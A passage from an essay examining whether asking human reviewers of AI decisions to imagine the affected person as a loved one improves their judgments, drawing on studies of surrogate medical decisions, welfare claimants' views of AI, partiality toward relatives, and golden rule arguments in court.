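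Imagining a person might still help a busy reviewer who would otherwise not think about the applicant at all. The experiments did not test this, because everyone in them, including the people given no special instruction, was already trying to work out what another person thought. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective taking could prompt people to use knowledge they would otherwise overlook. For instance, a reviewer might remember that someone who works nights will struggle to answer a telephone call at ten in the morning, and so interpret a missed interview differently. Asking her to consider the applicant's circumstances might work just as well as asking her to picture her sister.

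### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

Medicine offers a more serious test of whether being close to someone helps people know what that person would want. When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, an approach known as the *substituted judgment* standard. Researchers check relatives' accuracy by giving patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking the relatives to predict the patients' answers.

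*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives, found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by default.

In one comparison, relatives predicted patients' treatment wishes no better than a crude rule that used no knowledge of the individual patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives were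 right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than the 68% figure, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) shows the same problem. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of 200 pairs of patients and relatives agreed. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and 195 of the relatives predicted that they would, so about 95% would have agreed by chance. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18. Relatives identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. Similarly, an evaluator who only has to recognise ordinary preferences can seem insightful but misjudge the unusual person whom a standard procedure is most likely to treat badly.

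There is some evidence that being close to a person helps in judging their wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues note that in several studies physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than relatives did. A professional may therefore be more accurate if she relies on a relative's guess instead of her own. But this is a reason to ask a patient's sister about the patient, rather than to imagine one's own sister in the patient's place.

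Partners also overestimate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over with their partners' answers. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but on average they gave the exact answer for only 5.1 of 11 wishes and got the general direction right for 8.6. About 42% were wrong about whether choosing the place of death mattered to their partner.

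In this study, more confident people were somewhat more accurate. Those who thought they knew their partner's general wishes very well got about 0.7 more of the 11 exactly right than those who said they knew little. The difference is real but too small to justify relying on confidence instead of checking.

The evidence is mixed on whether couples who have already talked about these matters predict each other's choices more accurately. The 2006 review found no benefit from earlier discussions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), a review of 34 articles, lists two studies in which earlier discussion was associated with more accurate predictions, including one of 300 pairs, and two analyses of a sample of 2,750 pairs in which it was not. In Eyal and colleagues' last experiment, couples who had discussed specific questions a few minutes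 earlier improved only on those questions. A conversation years ago about not wanting to be a burden may therefore be little help in predicting whether someone would want a particular drug or machine.

Information about the situation can matter as much as information about the person. Clayton and colleagues describe a small experiment in which relatives predicted a patient's wishes. Some first watched a video of someone with advanced dementia, while others heard only a description of the disease. All those who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others, though 14 pairs are too few to give a reliable estimate of the difference. Reviewers might likewise learn more from a clear account of what a refused benefit does to a household than from trying to imagine it.

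A systematic review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* found that relatives predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. This need not conflict with the results from Eyal and colleagues, because the instruction corrects a misunderstanding of the task. In another study cited in the same paper, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. "Imagine that this is your mother" could have the opposite effect, by inviting reviewers to choose what they themselves would want for their mothers.

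### Imagining a welfare claimant

The study most relevant to AI is about welfare benefits. AI can process claims faster than public servants, but some systems have wrongly refused people or accused them of fraud. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied how many extra mistakes people would accept for a quicker decision, and whether claimants and non-claimants could predict each other's answers.

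The first study had 987 participants in the United States, who matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming welfare benefits. Participants were told that a public servant would take eight weeks to process a claim. They then considered 36 versions of an AI system that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. For each version, they marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The researchers randomly assigned people to answer either from their own position, as claimants or non-claimants, or from the other group's.

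People answering for themselves accepted about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were on average 5.9 scale points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. When non-claimants answered as claimants, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, but that estimate is less certain because the sample included far fewer claimants.

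The second study, with 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, was better designed to compare the groups. About 48% of participants claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The researchers registered their prediction that non-claimants would misjudge claimants, which they had not done for the American study. They paid people three pence for each prediction that fell within five points of the other group's true average. This study used 20 versions of the AI, which shortened a four-week wait by up to three weeks and made up to 20% more false rejections.

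| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false rejections accepted per week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Claimants' willingness compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' error about claimants | 6.4 too high (4.4 to 8.4) | 4.2 too high (2.6 to 5.7) |
| Claimants' error about non-claimants | 4.8 too low (0.5 to 9.2) | 0.9 too low (2.7 too low to 0.9 too high) |

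*Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

Payment did not remove the non-claimants' error, while claimants' predictions about non-claimants showed no reliable bias. Comparing the rows shows that imagining claimants' views helped non-claimants little. In the United Kingdom, the true gap between the groups was 5.7 points, and non-claimants' predictions were still 4.2 points too high. On average, they had moved only about a quarter of the way from their own group's view to the claimants'. In the United States, they had not moved towards the claimants' view at all. An error of four points on a 100-point scale would rarely change one reviewer's decision, but it could mislead a government that relied on non-claimants to predict what claimants would tolerate.

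The researchers found no credible evidence that the error was smaller among British non-claimants who knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits in the past or expected to claim soon. Knowing a claimant could mean having a neighbour on Universal Credit, which is a much weaker tie than having a sister who claims it, and nobody had to think about that person while answering. Still, this is the nearest available test of whether a link to an affected group helps people understand what the group wants from AI.

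In a third study, of 800 Americans split evenly between the groups, claimants judged the other group's preferences more accurately than non-claimants did only on speed. Participants chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy (measured by false rejections), and the researchers calculated how strongly each feature influenced the choices. Speed mattered about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants, while the two groups gave similar weight to accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both features, by 4.9 percentage points for accuracy. Claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants without a significant bias, but underestimated the importance of accuracy by 8 points.

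None of the three studies included people who predicted the other group's answers without taking its perspective, so we can't tell whether the instruction improved or worsened the predictions. In the American study, the prompt for the claimant's perspective began with "You are applying for a social benefit", which resembles an imagine-self instruction, so non-claimants may have reported what they themselves would want if they needed help. A person with savings and a steady job may fear a wrongful refusal less than someone who depends on the payment.

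### Knowing a mind and finding an error

How far these results apply to an evaluator depends on what counts as a correct judgment. If a correct judgment is one that matches another person's view, as in vicarious ratings, the experiments suggest asking that person or group instead of imagining them.

A reviewer checking a refused benefit claim has to judge the decision against the claimant's circumstances and the rules, rather than judge what the claimant thinks or feels. She could find from the payslips that the system had counted the same wage twice even if she misjudged the claimant's feelings, and predicting perfectly how much claimants distrust AI wouldn't guarantee that she found it. Poor insight into other minds therefore doesn't show that a prompt to imagine a loved one would fail to help reviewers find errors. The prompt could work by making her read the payslips more carefully, even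 if it taught her nothing about the claimant.

Asking the claimant could help with both tasks, because she can supply facts as well as describe her feelings. She may explain that the wages on file came from a job she left in March, which the reviewer couldn't learn by imagining her. Eyal and colleagues caution that people don't always tell the truth or know their own minds, and a refused claimant has an obvious interest in the outcome. The reviewer would still have to verify when she left the job, but would know from her answer to look into it.

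## Whose interests gain weight when the person imagined is close

An evaluator who feels for one applicant may give that applicant's interests more weight than other people's and reach a different decision on the same facts. Experiments give some support for this. Empathy for a single stranger makes people more willing to break a fair rule, and many people say they would protect friends and relatives from the consequences of serious wrongdoing. Whether this partiality is an error depends partly on the evaluator's role, because people generally approve of favouring family in private life.

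### Moving one child up a waiting list

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson et al. (1995) tested whether empathy can lead people to treat others unfairly. In their first experiment, participants acted as supervisors who assigned workers to tasks, some more attractive than others. Participants who felt no special empathy tended to assign the tasks fairly. The researchers led other participants to feel empathy for one worker, and these participants were more likely to favor that worker.

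In the second experiment, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child waiting for help from a charity. The researchers asked some listeners to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. Each listener could then move her into a group that would receive help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About 73% of those who imagined her feelings moved her, compared with about 33% of those who stayed objective.

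One explanation is that the listeners forgot about the other children. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care*, a discussion paper on health care, describes empathy as a motive that often directs attention to one individual at the expense of others. If that is the problem, showing a reviewer the other patients' files should help. But the supervisors in the first experiment who favoured the worker seem to have done so knowingly, since they agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Their concern for one person outweighed their sense of justice, so reminding them of other people might not have changed their decision.

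The gap between 73% and 33% may also overstate how much an instruction to imagine would affect an ordinary reviewer. The comparison group was trying to stay objective, which itself lowers concern. Listeners given no instruction might have moved Sheri almost as often as those who imagined her feelings. If so, ordinary reviewers already tend to favour the applicant in front of them, and asking them to stay detached would protect everyone else on the list.

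Sheri was a stranger to all of them. A prompt to imagine a loved one adds the loyalties of a relationship to any empathy the reviewer already feels.

### When the loved one is at fault

People are more reluctant to report a crime when a relative committed it. In *"But He's My Brother"*, Lee and Holyoak (2020) asked adults about hypothetical crimes by a brother or a stranger. Participants were less willing to report the brother, whether or not he was clearly guilty (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020, *What We Owe to Family*), so doubt about his guilt can't be the whole explanation.

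In an audit of a fraud-detection system, deliberate leniency would be easier to notice than a biased reading of the evidence. A reviewer who knowingly spares her brother has no good reason to give a manager, while one who has persuaded herself that his odd payments were innocent can sincerely offer plausible reasons. Hit and false-alarm rates may not distinguish the two effects, because a general tilt towards innocent explanations can produce the same rates as deliberate leniency. Researchers could ask reviewers to rate each piece of evidence before reaching a verdict, which would show whether the relationship had changed how they read the facts.

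*Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest set of experiments on protecting loved ones, with 10 studies and 2,847 people. Participants consistently expected to protect people close to them who had behaved immorally, especially when the act was very serious. The University of Michigan's news summary, *Commit a crime?*, gives theft, blackmail and groping as examples and reports that the effect of severity surprised the researchers. Severity may have this effect because a serious accusation exposes the loved one to a heavier penalty. A reviewer with the same inclination would be least reliable in the most serious cases.

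The participants only predicted what they would do in imagined situations. Matthew Warren notes in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that nobody observed their actual behavior. Weidman and colleagues suspect that people may underestimate their willingness to lie for someone they love. But the hypothetical setting is less of a weakness for a loved-one prompt, since the evaluator also only imagines that her relative is involved.

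The size of the effect varies between countries. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people to name someone close to them or someone distant. Participants then imagined seeing that person commit a crime and being questioned about it by a police officer. Higher scores on a scale from 1 to 6 meant a greater likelihood of protecting the offender. Americans averaged 4.51 for a close person and 3.45 for a distant one. The Japanese averages were 3.56 and 3.15, so closeness made less than half as much difference in Japan. Americans tended to see staying silent as loyal, while Japanese participants were more likely to see reporting the crime as loyal. A company that gives the same prompt to raters in several countries may therefore get more partial judgments in some than in others.

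In four experiments reported in *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021), Soter and colleagues asked participants what they would do, and what they morally should do, if someone close or distant behaved badly. Participants thought they should protect close others somewhat more than distant ones, but expected to protect them far more than they should. An evaluator who shares this pattern could favour someone close to her more than she thinks is right, so telling her that favouritism is wrong would add little to what she already believes.

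People can also be lenient towards a loved one who they think did something wrong. In *The Relational Nature of Punishment*, participants wanted less official punishment for close others but punished them more themselves. A close other's offence also made them blame themselves and take on the roles of both victim and perpetrator, and these effects grew stronger as the relationship became closer. A sister who is furious with her brother may want to deal with him herself. A review form for a flagged benefit claim gives her no way to do that, so the only part of her reaction that can affect the decision is her reluctance to hand him over to the authorities.

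People may be less partial when they think about a dilemma using their own name instead of "I" and "me". In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), one of the *Punish or Protect?* researchers describes asking some participants to think about the study's dilemma this way. They became more likely to say they would tell the truth about their friend. The researchers think the change of language helped people reason more objectively. A reviewer called Maria could try this by asking herself what Maria should do with the file. A loved-one prompt has the opposite effect because it makes an impersonal case feel personal.

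### When the loved one gains or loses

In all these crime experiments, the loved one was the wrongdoer. Most people who apply for a loan or wait for a hospital bed have done nothing wrong, so a loyal reviewer has no wrongdoing to cover up. Loyalty could still change how much evidence she needs before she objects, and a simple calculation shows in which direction.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that the probability of an AI decision being wrong is *p*. Letting a wrong decision stand does an amount of harm *M*, and objecting to a right one does an amount of harm *F*. If she wants to minimise expected harm, she should object when

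pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M).

If the two harms are equal, she should object whenever the decision is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose she counts harm to her father three times as heavily as harm to anyone else, and the decision is about the last intensive-care bed.

If the system denied her father the bed, missing an error would hurt him and a mistaken objection would hurt the other patient, so her threshold falls to F / (F + 3M). If the system gave him the bed, missing an error would hurt the other patient and a mistaken objection would hurt her father, so her threshold rises to 3F / (3F + M). When F and M are equal, she would object to the first decision if she were at least 25% sure it was wrong, but to the second only if she were at least 75% sure. The same reversal could arise when a relative is inside a self-driving car instead of in front of it.

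The factor of three is invented, but any factor above one moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. In an audit with equal numbers of both kinds of decision, the extra objections and the missing ones could roughly cancel out. A researcher who counted only total objections might conclude that the prompt had no effect, even though it had changed who was protected from errors.

The evidence on each half of this prediction is indirect. For the person harmed, *From injustice to action* (2019) reports a preregistered experiment with 406 participants on compensating victims of unequal treatment. Encouraging empathy with the victim was linked indirectly, apparently through anger, to seeing the inequality as unjust. This fits the idea that imagining the person harmed makes a reviewer more willing to object to a refusal, but it doesn't show that she would be right more often.

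Lupoli et al. (2017) asked participants to evaluate a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. Participants made to feel compassion for the writer told more *prosocial lies*, meaning lies intended to benefit someone else. They could have done so while knowing that the essay was bad. Similarly, a reviewer could recognise that an AI system had given her daughter an undeserved mark and still approve it. A rater who compares a chatbot's answers with her father in mind might likewise prefer a comforting answer to an accurate one.

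Closeness can also change which of a person's interests count most. Jenkins (2019), in *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, described accident victims who could go on living only if they went on suffering. Participants were more willing to let a friend die than a stranger. They were also more willing to let someone die after taking that person's perspective than after considering the person from afar. With more empathy, participants gave more weight to ending suffering and less to prolonging life.

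This result complicates the idea that imagining a loved one simply makes people more protective. If an AI system recommends continuing a painful treatment, a reviewer who imagines her mother as the patient may object, while one who imagines a stranger would accept it. Both want to help the patient, but they disagree about what would help. The right answer depends on what the patient wants, which relatives often predict poorly.

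### From family to group

Many families share a language, a religion or a neighbourhood, so a reviewer who pictures her sister may also be picturing someone from her own group. Her partiality towards her sister could then lead her to favour that group over others.

*Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reports two laboratory experiments. In one, empathy had a stronger effect on people's intentions to help when the person in need belonged to their own cultural group. The other repeated the finding with groups that the researchers had created, so the difference didn't depend on a long history of mistrust. The result concerns how strongly empathy leads to helping, not only how much empathy people feel. A prompt could therefore raise people's concern equally for every applicant and still lead them to help some more than others.

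The consequences for an AI system depend on which groups the reviewers come from. If eight of ten reviewers belong to a majority group and two to a minority, and files are assigned at random, a majority applicant has an 80% chance of getting a reviewer from the same group, while a minority applicant has a 20% chance. Even if all the reviewers favor their own group equally, minority applicants benefit much less from that bias.

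If the system itself wrongly rejects minority applicants more often, a reviewer who is partial to the minority will look harder at those rejections and may correct some. A reviewer who is partial to the majority has less motive to look, and may spend her effort overturning rejections of majority applicants instead. In this example, a prompt that strengthened both loyalties equally would tend to widen the gap, because four times as many reviewers favour the majority.

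Strong empathy doesn't always go with strong favouritism. Law et al. (2026) compared ordinary people with two groups of altruists: people who had donated organs to strangers, and effective altruists, who use evidence to decide how to help strangers as much as possible. They argue that empathy and reasoning may work together to reduce parochial bias. But both groups of altruists were already unusual in how they helped strangers, so the comparison can't show that encouraging empathy in a typical reviewer would make her impartial.

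### Whether partiality is an error

Many people would not consider extra weight for a loved one a distortion, though it has looked like one so far. McManus and colleagues begin with the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that strangers should matter to us about as much as the people we love, or at least much more than they usually do. When his mother had Alzheimer's disease, Singer spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and remarked that "it is different when it's your mother".

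Defenders of *special obligations* think he was right to treat her differently. They believe that being someone's child or parent creates duties one doesn't have towards strangers, so a person who gave his mother no priority would be failing her. Ordinary people often agree. Hughes (2017) reports in the title of a paper on moral dilemmas that impartial actors "are seen as less moral than partial ones".

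McManus and colleagues tested when this holds. In one story, John sees two people moving into his building, a stranger and a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years, and helps only one of them. In all five experiments, participants thought better of someone like John in everyday settings if he helped the relative instead of the stranger. When only one person needed help, this preference disappeared or reversed. In the first experiment, with 209 Americans, people who helped a stranger scored 6.27 out of 7 for moral goodness, and those who helped a relative scored 6.07.

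The fifth experiment, with 388 Americans, added jobs that require impartiality. For example, two students ask to meet with a professor named Debbie, who has time for only one of them. One of the students is her cousin's daughter. The table shows how participants rated people who had to choose between a stranger and a relative.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Everyday setting, helped stranger | Everyday setting, helped relative | Impartial role, helped stranger | Impartial role, helped relative |
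|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral goodness | 4.56 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.43 | 5.44 | 4.78 | 4.34 |
| Fulfilled an obligation | 4.00 | 5.21 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

Participants preferred the person who helped family in everyday settings, but the one who helped the stranger in impartial roles, where they also thought that this person had done more to fulfil an obligation. The preference for helping the stranger was weaker, at 0.35 points in moral goodness compared with 0.78 for helping family. When someone in an impartial role turned down a single request, participants judged the refusal about the same whether the request came from a relative (3.33) or a stranger (3.32). In everyday settings, they judged refusing a relative clearly worse.

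A person who reviews loan refusals or hospital allocations is in Debbie's position. An institution gave her power over strangers, who have no say in who her relatives are. If she gave her own sister's application extra weight, most people would expect her to hand the file to a colleague. On this view, favoring her sister is an error when she is reviewing applications, even though partiality is a good trait in a sister.

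The experiments measure what people approve of, not what is right, so they can't settle the moral question. All the participants were Americans recruited online, and McManus and colleagues expect different results in cultures that put relationship duties above justice. The relatives in the scenarios were also mostly distant cousins whom the main character hadn't seen in years. People might be more forgiving of Debbie if the second student were her daughter.

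Even if a reviewer owes her sister special treatment at work, imagining the applicant as her sister can't create the same obligation to the applicant. Special obligations come from real relationships, with a shared history and often shared dependence. A reviewer who follows a loved-one prompt would be acting on a loyalty she owes to somebody else, so a defender of special obligations has as much reason to object as Singer does.

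Some evaluators have a legitimate reason to take sides. A patient advocate who checks an AI system's refusals is supposed to press the affected patients' case, as long as somebody else represents the hospital and the other patients. A rater recruited by developers to speak for her community has a similar role. Caring more about one party may be part of these evaluators' job, but they should still know whose interests they represent, and a prompt to imagine their own relatives may make that less clear to them.

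### Extending concern to strangers

A better defence of starting with a loved one doesn't involve favouring anyone. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, develops it from Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. In one of Mengzi's dialogues, King Xuan sees an ox being led to sacrifice. He can't bear its frightened look, so he spares it and orders that a sheep be used instead.

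The king favored the ox he saw, as Batson's listeners favored Sheri, and a sheep he never saw was killed in its place. Mengzi nevertheless argues that a king who can pity an ox can learn to care for his people. Schwitzgebel puts the reasoning in three steps: I care about one person and want something for them; a more distant person is similar in the relevant way; so I want the same for that person. He finds this more appealing than imagining oneself in another's place, because it starts from concern for someone else instead of self-interest.

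He is not aware of any direct test of whether it works better, but he offers suggestive evidence from a study in which participants read one of 90 arguments for giving to charity and then decided how much of a $10 bonus to donate. In the argument that won the first phase, readers were asked how much they would pay to save their own child from blindness, and told that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter at least a thousandth as much. An independent coder later judged that six of the 90 arguments extended concern from near to far. Readers of those six donated an average of $3.86, compared with $3.38 for readers of the rest. Readers of the eight arguments that involved taking another perspective donated $3.29, slightly less than readers of the others.

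The 48-cent difference is about as large as any the study found between types of argument, but the researchers didn't plan this comparison, and six arguments can differ from the other 84 in many ways. Donors also faced an easier choice than many reviewers do, because their gifts cost them money but took nothing from another child on a list.

When people compete for the same thing, concern has to extend to everyone affected. In the hospital bed calculation, the reviewer's threshold moved because she tripled the weight of harm to one patient. If she triples it for both, the threshold becomes 3F / (3F + 3M), which is the same as before. She cares more about both patients without favoring either. If a mistaken objection only takes up hospital staff time, however, her threshold still falls, because she now gives harm to any patient more weight relative to the hospital's inconvenience.

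A reviewer could also consider exactly what she would want for her sister. She might want the loan approved, but she can't want that for every applicant without ignoring whether they can repay it. If she would want someone to read her sister's payslips twice and phone before refusing, she can want the same for every applicant, provided she has the time.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, concede that empathy is spontaneously biased towards people who are near and can't take in large numbers, but argue that reason can partly correct this because people can choose whom to imagine. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also defends empathy against the charge that it is inherently partial. The prompt "Imagine that the applicant is your sister" leaves correcting the bias entirely to the evaluator. It doesn't mention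 the next applicant, or the person who will lose the bed if she objects.

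## Whether evaluators become harsher or more cautious

Imagining her sister as the applicant could make an evaluator stricter with the AI system, even if she still treated every applicant alike. Some experiments suggest this, since people tend to judge a wrong as more serious when the victim is family and punish more on a friend's behalf than on a stranger's. Medical choices are harder to predict because caution on a loved one's behalf can mean either acting or holding back. Few of these experiments asked people to judge both sound and bad decisions, so most can't show whether stricter evaluators would catch more errors or only object more often.

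### Golden rule arguments in court

American courts have long dealt with something very like a loved-one prompt, the *golden rule argument*, in which a lawyer asks jurors to imagine themselves, or someone they care about, in the place of one of the parties. Randall (2014), in *Caudle v. District of Columbia*, reports that every federal appeals court to consider the question has ruled the argument improper when jurors are setting damages, because sympathy may lead them to award too much money. A California court said in 1976 that the argument invites each juror to become a "personal partisan advocate" for the injured party.

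The appeals courts disagree about whether lawyers may use the argument on liability, the question of whether the defendant is legally responsible at all. The Second, Fifth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits allow it. Jurors often have to decide whether someone acted as a reasonable person would have, and imagining the situation can help them do it. In *Burrage v. Harrell* (1976), a car missed its exit and stopped or backed up on an interstate highway, and the driver behind it had an accident. That driver's lawyer asked the jurors to put themselves in his place. The Fifth Circuit did not find this unduly emotional, partly because the trial judge had explained the legal standard fully. In *Shultz v. Rice* (1986), a lawyer made the same request on behalf of a doctor who had given a hormone to a pregnant woman and said he had no reason to suspect the pregnancy. The Tenth Circuit thought the request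 directed jurors to what the doctor knew at the time.

The Third Circuit and the D.C. Circuit forbid the argument on liability too, because they think sympathy can distort that decision just as easily. In *Caudle*, Black police officers in Washington sued over retaliation for a discrimination complaint. Their lawyer asked the jurors whether they would hesitate to speak up if their boss would then call a meeting of the entire office. The jury awarded $900,000. The trial judge had sustained objections to the remarks and told the jury to disregard them, but the D.C. Circuit still reversed the judge's refusal to order a new trial. Randall thinks the D.C. Circuit went too far. The legal test was whether a reasonable employee would have found the employer's conduct materially adverse, and Randall considers the argument a useful way to explain such a standard.

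Someone who reviews AI decisions must judge both whether a decision was wrong and how much harm it did. In *Burrage* and *Shultz*, jurors imagined being the person whose conduct they had to judge, with the information that person had. A loan reviewer would do the equivalent by imagining herself as the official who first had to decide on the application. A loved-one prompt asks her to side with the applicant instead, which is closer to what the courts forbid.

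These rulings are evidence of what judges fear, not of how jurors behave. In *The Golden Rule*, Blumberg (2024) finds no empirical evidence that the argument turns jurors into partisans, and wonders whether the rule was really meant to keep awards down. He is a trial lawyer advising others who represent injured people, so he has a professional interest in the answer. But he also gives a good reason for the rule. If a plaintiff has lost the little finger of his left hand, and a juror who is a famous violinist asks what that injury would be worth to her, her answer will be far too high for most plaintiffs.

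Evaluators may imagine relatives in very different circumstances. A refused loan hurts a sister who is behind on her rent much more than one with savings. Two reviewers who follow the same prompt could therefore rate the same refusal further apart than they would without it, one more harshly and the other more leniently. A researcher who looked only at the average rating would miss this wider spread.

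### When the wording changes the question

Blumberg believes that the argument raises awards, and he cites *Framing the Jury* (McCaffery, Kahneman and Spitzer, 1995) as finding that it nearly doubled them. But the two wordings in that research differed in more than how much sympathy they might arouse. One asked what it would take to make a person whole after an injury. The other asked for a "selling price", the amount a person would have to receive beforehand to agree to the injury.

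People value the same thing differently depending on whether they see it as a gain or a loss. Someone naming a price for accepting an injury starts out healthy and considers giving that up, while someone setting compensation starts from the injury and considers what money could add. A juror might think $50,000 is fair compensation for a broken leg but refuse to have her own leg broken for less than $100,000, even if she feels equally sorry for the plaintiff when she gives each figure.

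The argument that California forbids combines the two changes. In 1966 the state's Supreme Court described it as asking jurors to put themselves in the plaintiff's shoes and award what they would "charge" to undergo equivalent pain. Asking jurors to name a price is enough to explain a large increase in awards, so if awards double after such a speech, that is poor evidence that imagining someone's suffering makes people harsher.

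Someone writing a loved-one prompt can easily change the question by accident, from "Was this refusal correct?" to "Would you accept this refusal if the applicant were your sister?" A reviewer could believe that a bank applied its rules correctly and still fight the refusal if the applicant were her sister. Likewise, a rater may consider a chatbot's medical answer accurate but prefer that her father see a doctor rather than rely on it. If she rates the answer as more harmful after the prompt, she may only be reporting that preference.

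An experiment could separate the effect of imagining a parent from the effect of the question raters answer. One group would answer "How much harm would this answer do to the person who asked?", and half of them would first imagine a parent asking. A second group could answer the question about acceptability, again with and without imagining a parent. Comparing the raters within each group would then show the effect of imagining.

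### Harsher when the victim is close

Research on punishment gives better evidence about relationships. Many studies have reported that people will punish someone for wronging a third person, but the results are mixed, and most come from money games that put participants in a position to punish. Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough ran five experiments that used insults instead. Participants punished people who insulted them and, to a lesser extent, people who insulted a friend, but they did not punish people who insulted a stranger.

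A reviewer judging a stranger's case is like the participants who watched a stranger receive an insult. If imagining her sister as the applicant made her react even a little more as she would for a friend, she would object more. But the participants had witnessed the insult, while a loved-one prompt is hypothetical. Punishment also differs from objecting to an AI decision because it hurts the offender, while a successful objection mainly helps the applicant. A reviewer could therefore have good reason to object without wanting to punish anyone.

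*Does it matter who harmed whom?* (McKee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured judgments of wrongness in more than 6,000 people in Brazil, China, Romania, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read four short stories about either emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend had left him, or physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man. The offender and the victim could each be a stranger or a member of the participant's family. Participants rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 100 and reported how close they felt to both people.

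The most relevant comparison for a reviewer is between a stranger hurting a relative and a stranger hurting another stranger, since the AI system is also a stranger. For emotional harm, participants who felt equally close to the offender and the victim rated the act 4.8 points more wrong when the victim was family. That understates the effect of a real attachment, since most people feel closer to a relative than to a stranger who mocks him. The researchers' statistical model implies that people would rate a stranger hurting a very close relative about 12 points more wrong than a stranger hurting another stranger.

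The pattern did not hold for every pair. When a family member did the emotional harm, participants who felt equally close to both people judged it about 3.5 points worse if the victim was a stranger than if the victim was family. For physical harm, participants who felt much closer to the victim than to the offender rated a stranger's attack about equally wrong whether it hurt a relative or another stranger. Their ratings may have had little room to rise, because ratings of physical harm were already above 90 in the model's baseline case.

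The raters' backgrounds mattered at least as much as whom they imagined. Brazilian participants rated emotional harm about 15 points more wrong than American or Chinese participants did. Culture may not explain all of this difference, because the Brazilian sample was mostly university students and 78% female. Still, a company that hired raters in several countries could see larger differences between countries than a loved-one prompt produced within any one of them.

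Sentences in real courts also vary with the victim. McKee and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Baldus and others of American defendants charged with murder. A death sentence was 4.3 times as likely when the victim was white as when the victim was Black, even after the researchers accounted for 39 nonracial factors. Nobody had asked the jurors to imagine a relative, but the result shows that severity can rise for only some victims.

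Every story in the six-country study described something wrong. That suits research on how bad people think an act is, but most of the decisions a reviewer checks are correct. A participant who rated cruelty 12 points worse might have judged harmless acts as before, or might have begun to see harm in those too. The study would have needed stories about innocent behaviour to show which happened.

### Choosing treatment as a parent or a doctor

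Experiments on medical choices provide a standard for judging which option is better. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 people from a demographically balanced internet sample to each imagine being a patient, a parent deciding for a child, a physician treating one patient, or a medical director writing guidelines for many. Everyone read about a vaccine for a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. In both cases, the risk of death was 10% without treatment and 5% with it, according to Patient Care's *Making Theoretical Avian Flu Vaccine Choices*.

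| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
| Parent of the patient | 57% | 72% |
| Physician treating one patient | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director writing guidelines | 63% | 68% |

Treatment gave the better chance of survival, but about half of the people who imagined being the patient turned down the vaccine. This fits *omission bias*, the tendency to accept a greater risk from doing nothing to avoid causing harm by acting. People who imagined being the patient's parent chose treatment more often than those who imagined being the patient in both scenarios, so imagining that a child's life was at stake seems to have improved people's choices.

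Reviewers usually start from a professional role, though, not from the patient's position, and the results in the table are much less encouraging when parents are compared with physicians. Parents were 16 percentage points less likely than physicians to choose the vaccine, and only 4 points more likely to choose chemotherapy. A doctor who checks an AI system's vaccine recommendation might therefore do worse if she imagined the patient as her own child.

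The improvement over patients also has two possible explanations. Treatment was the safer option in both scenarios, so participants would have given the same answers whether they had become better at comparing risks or keener on treatment. A version in which the vaccine killed more people than the flu would have distinguished the two. Parents who were better at comparing risks would refuse that vaccine, while parents who just wanted to do something would accept it more often than patients did.

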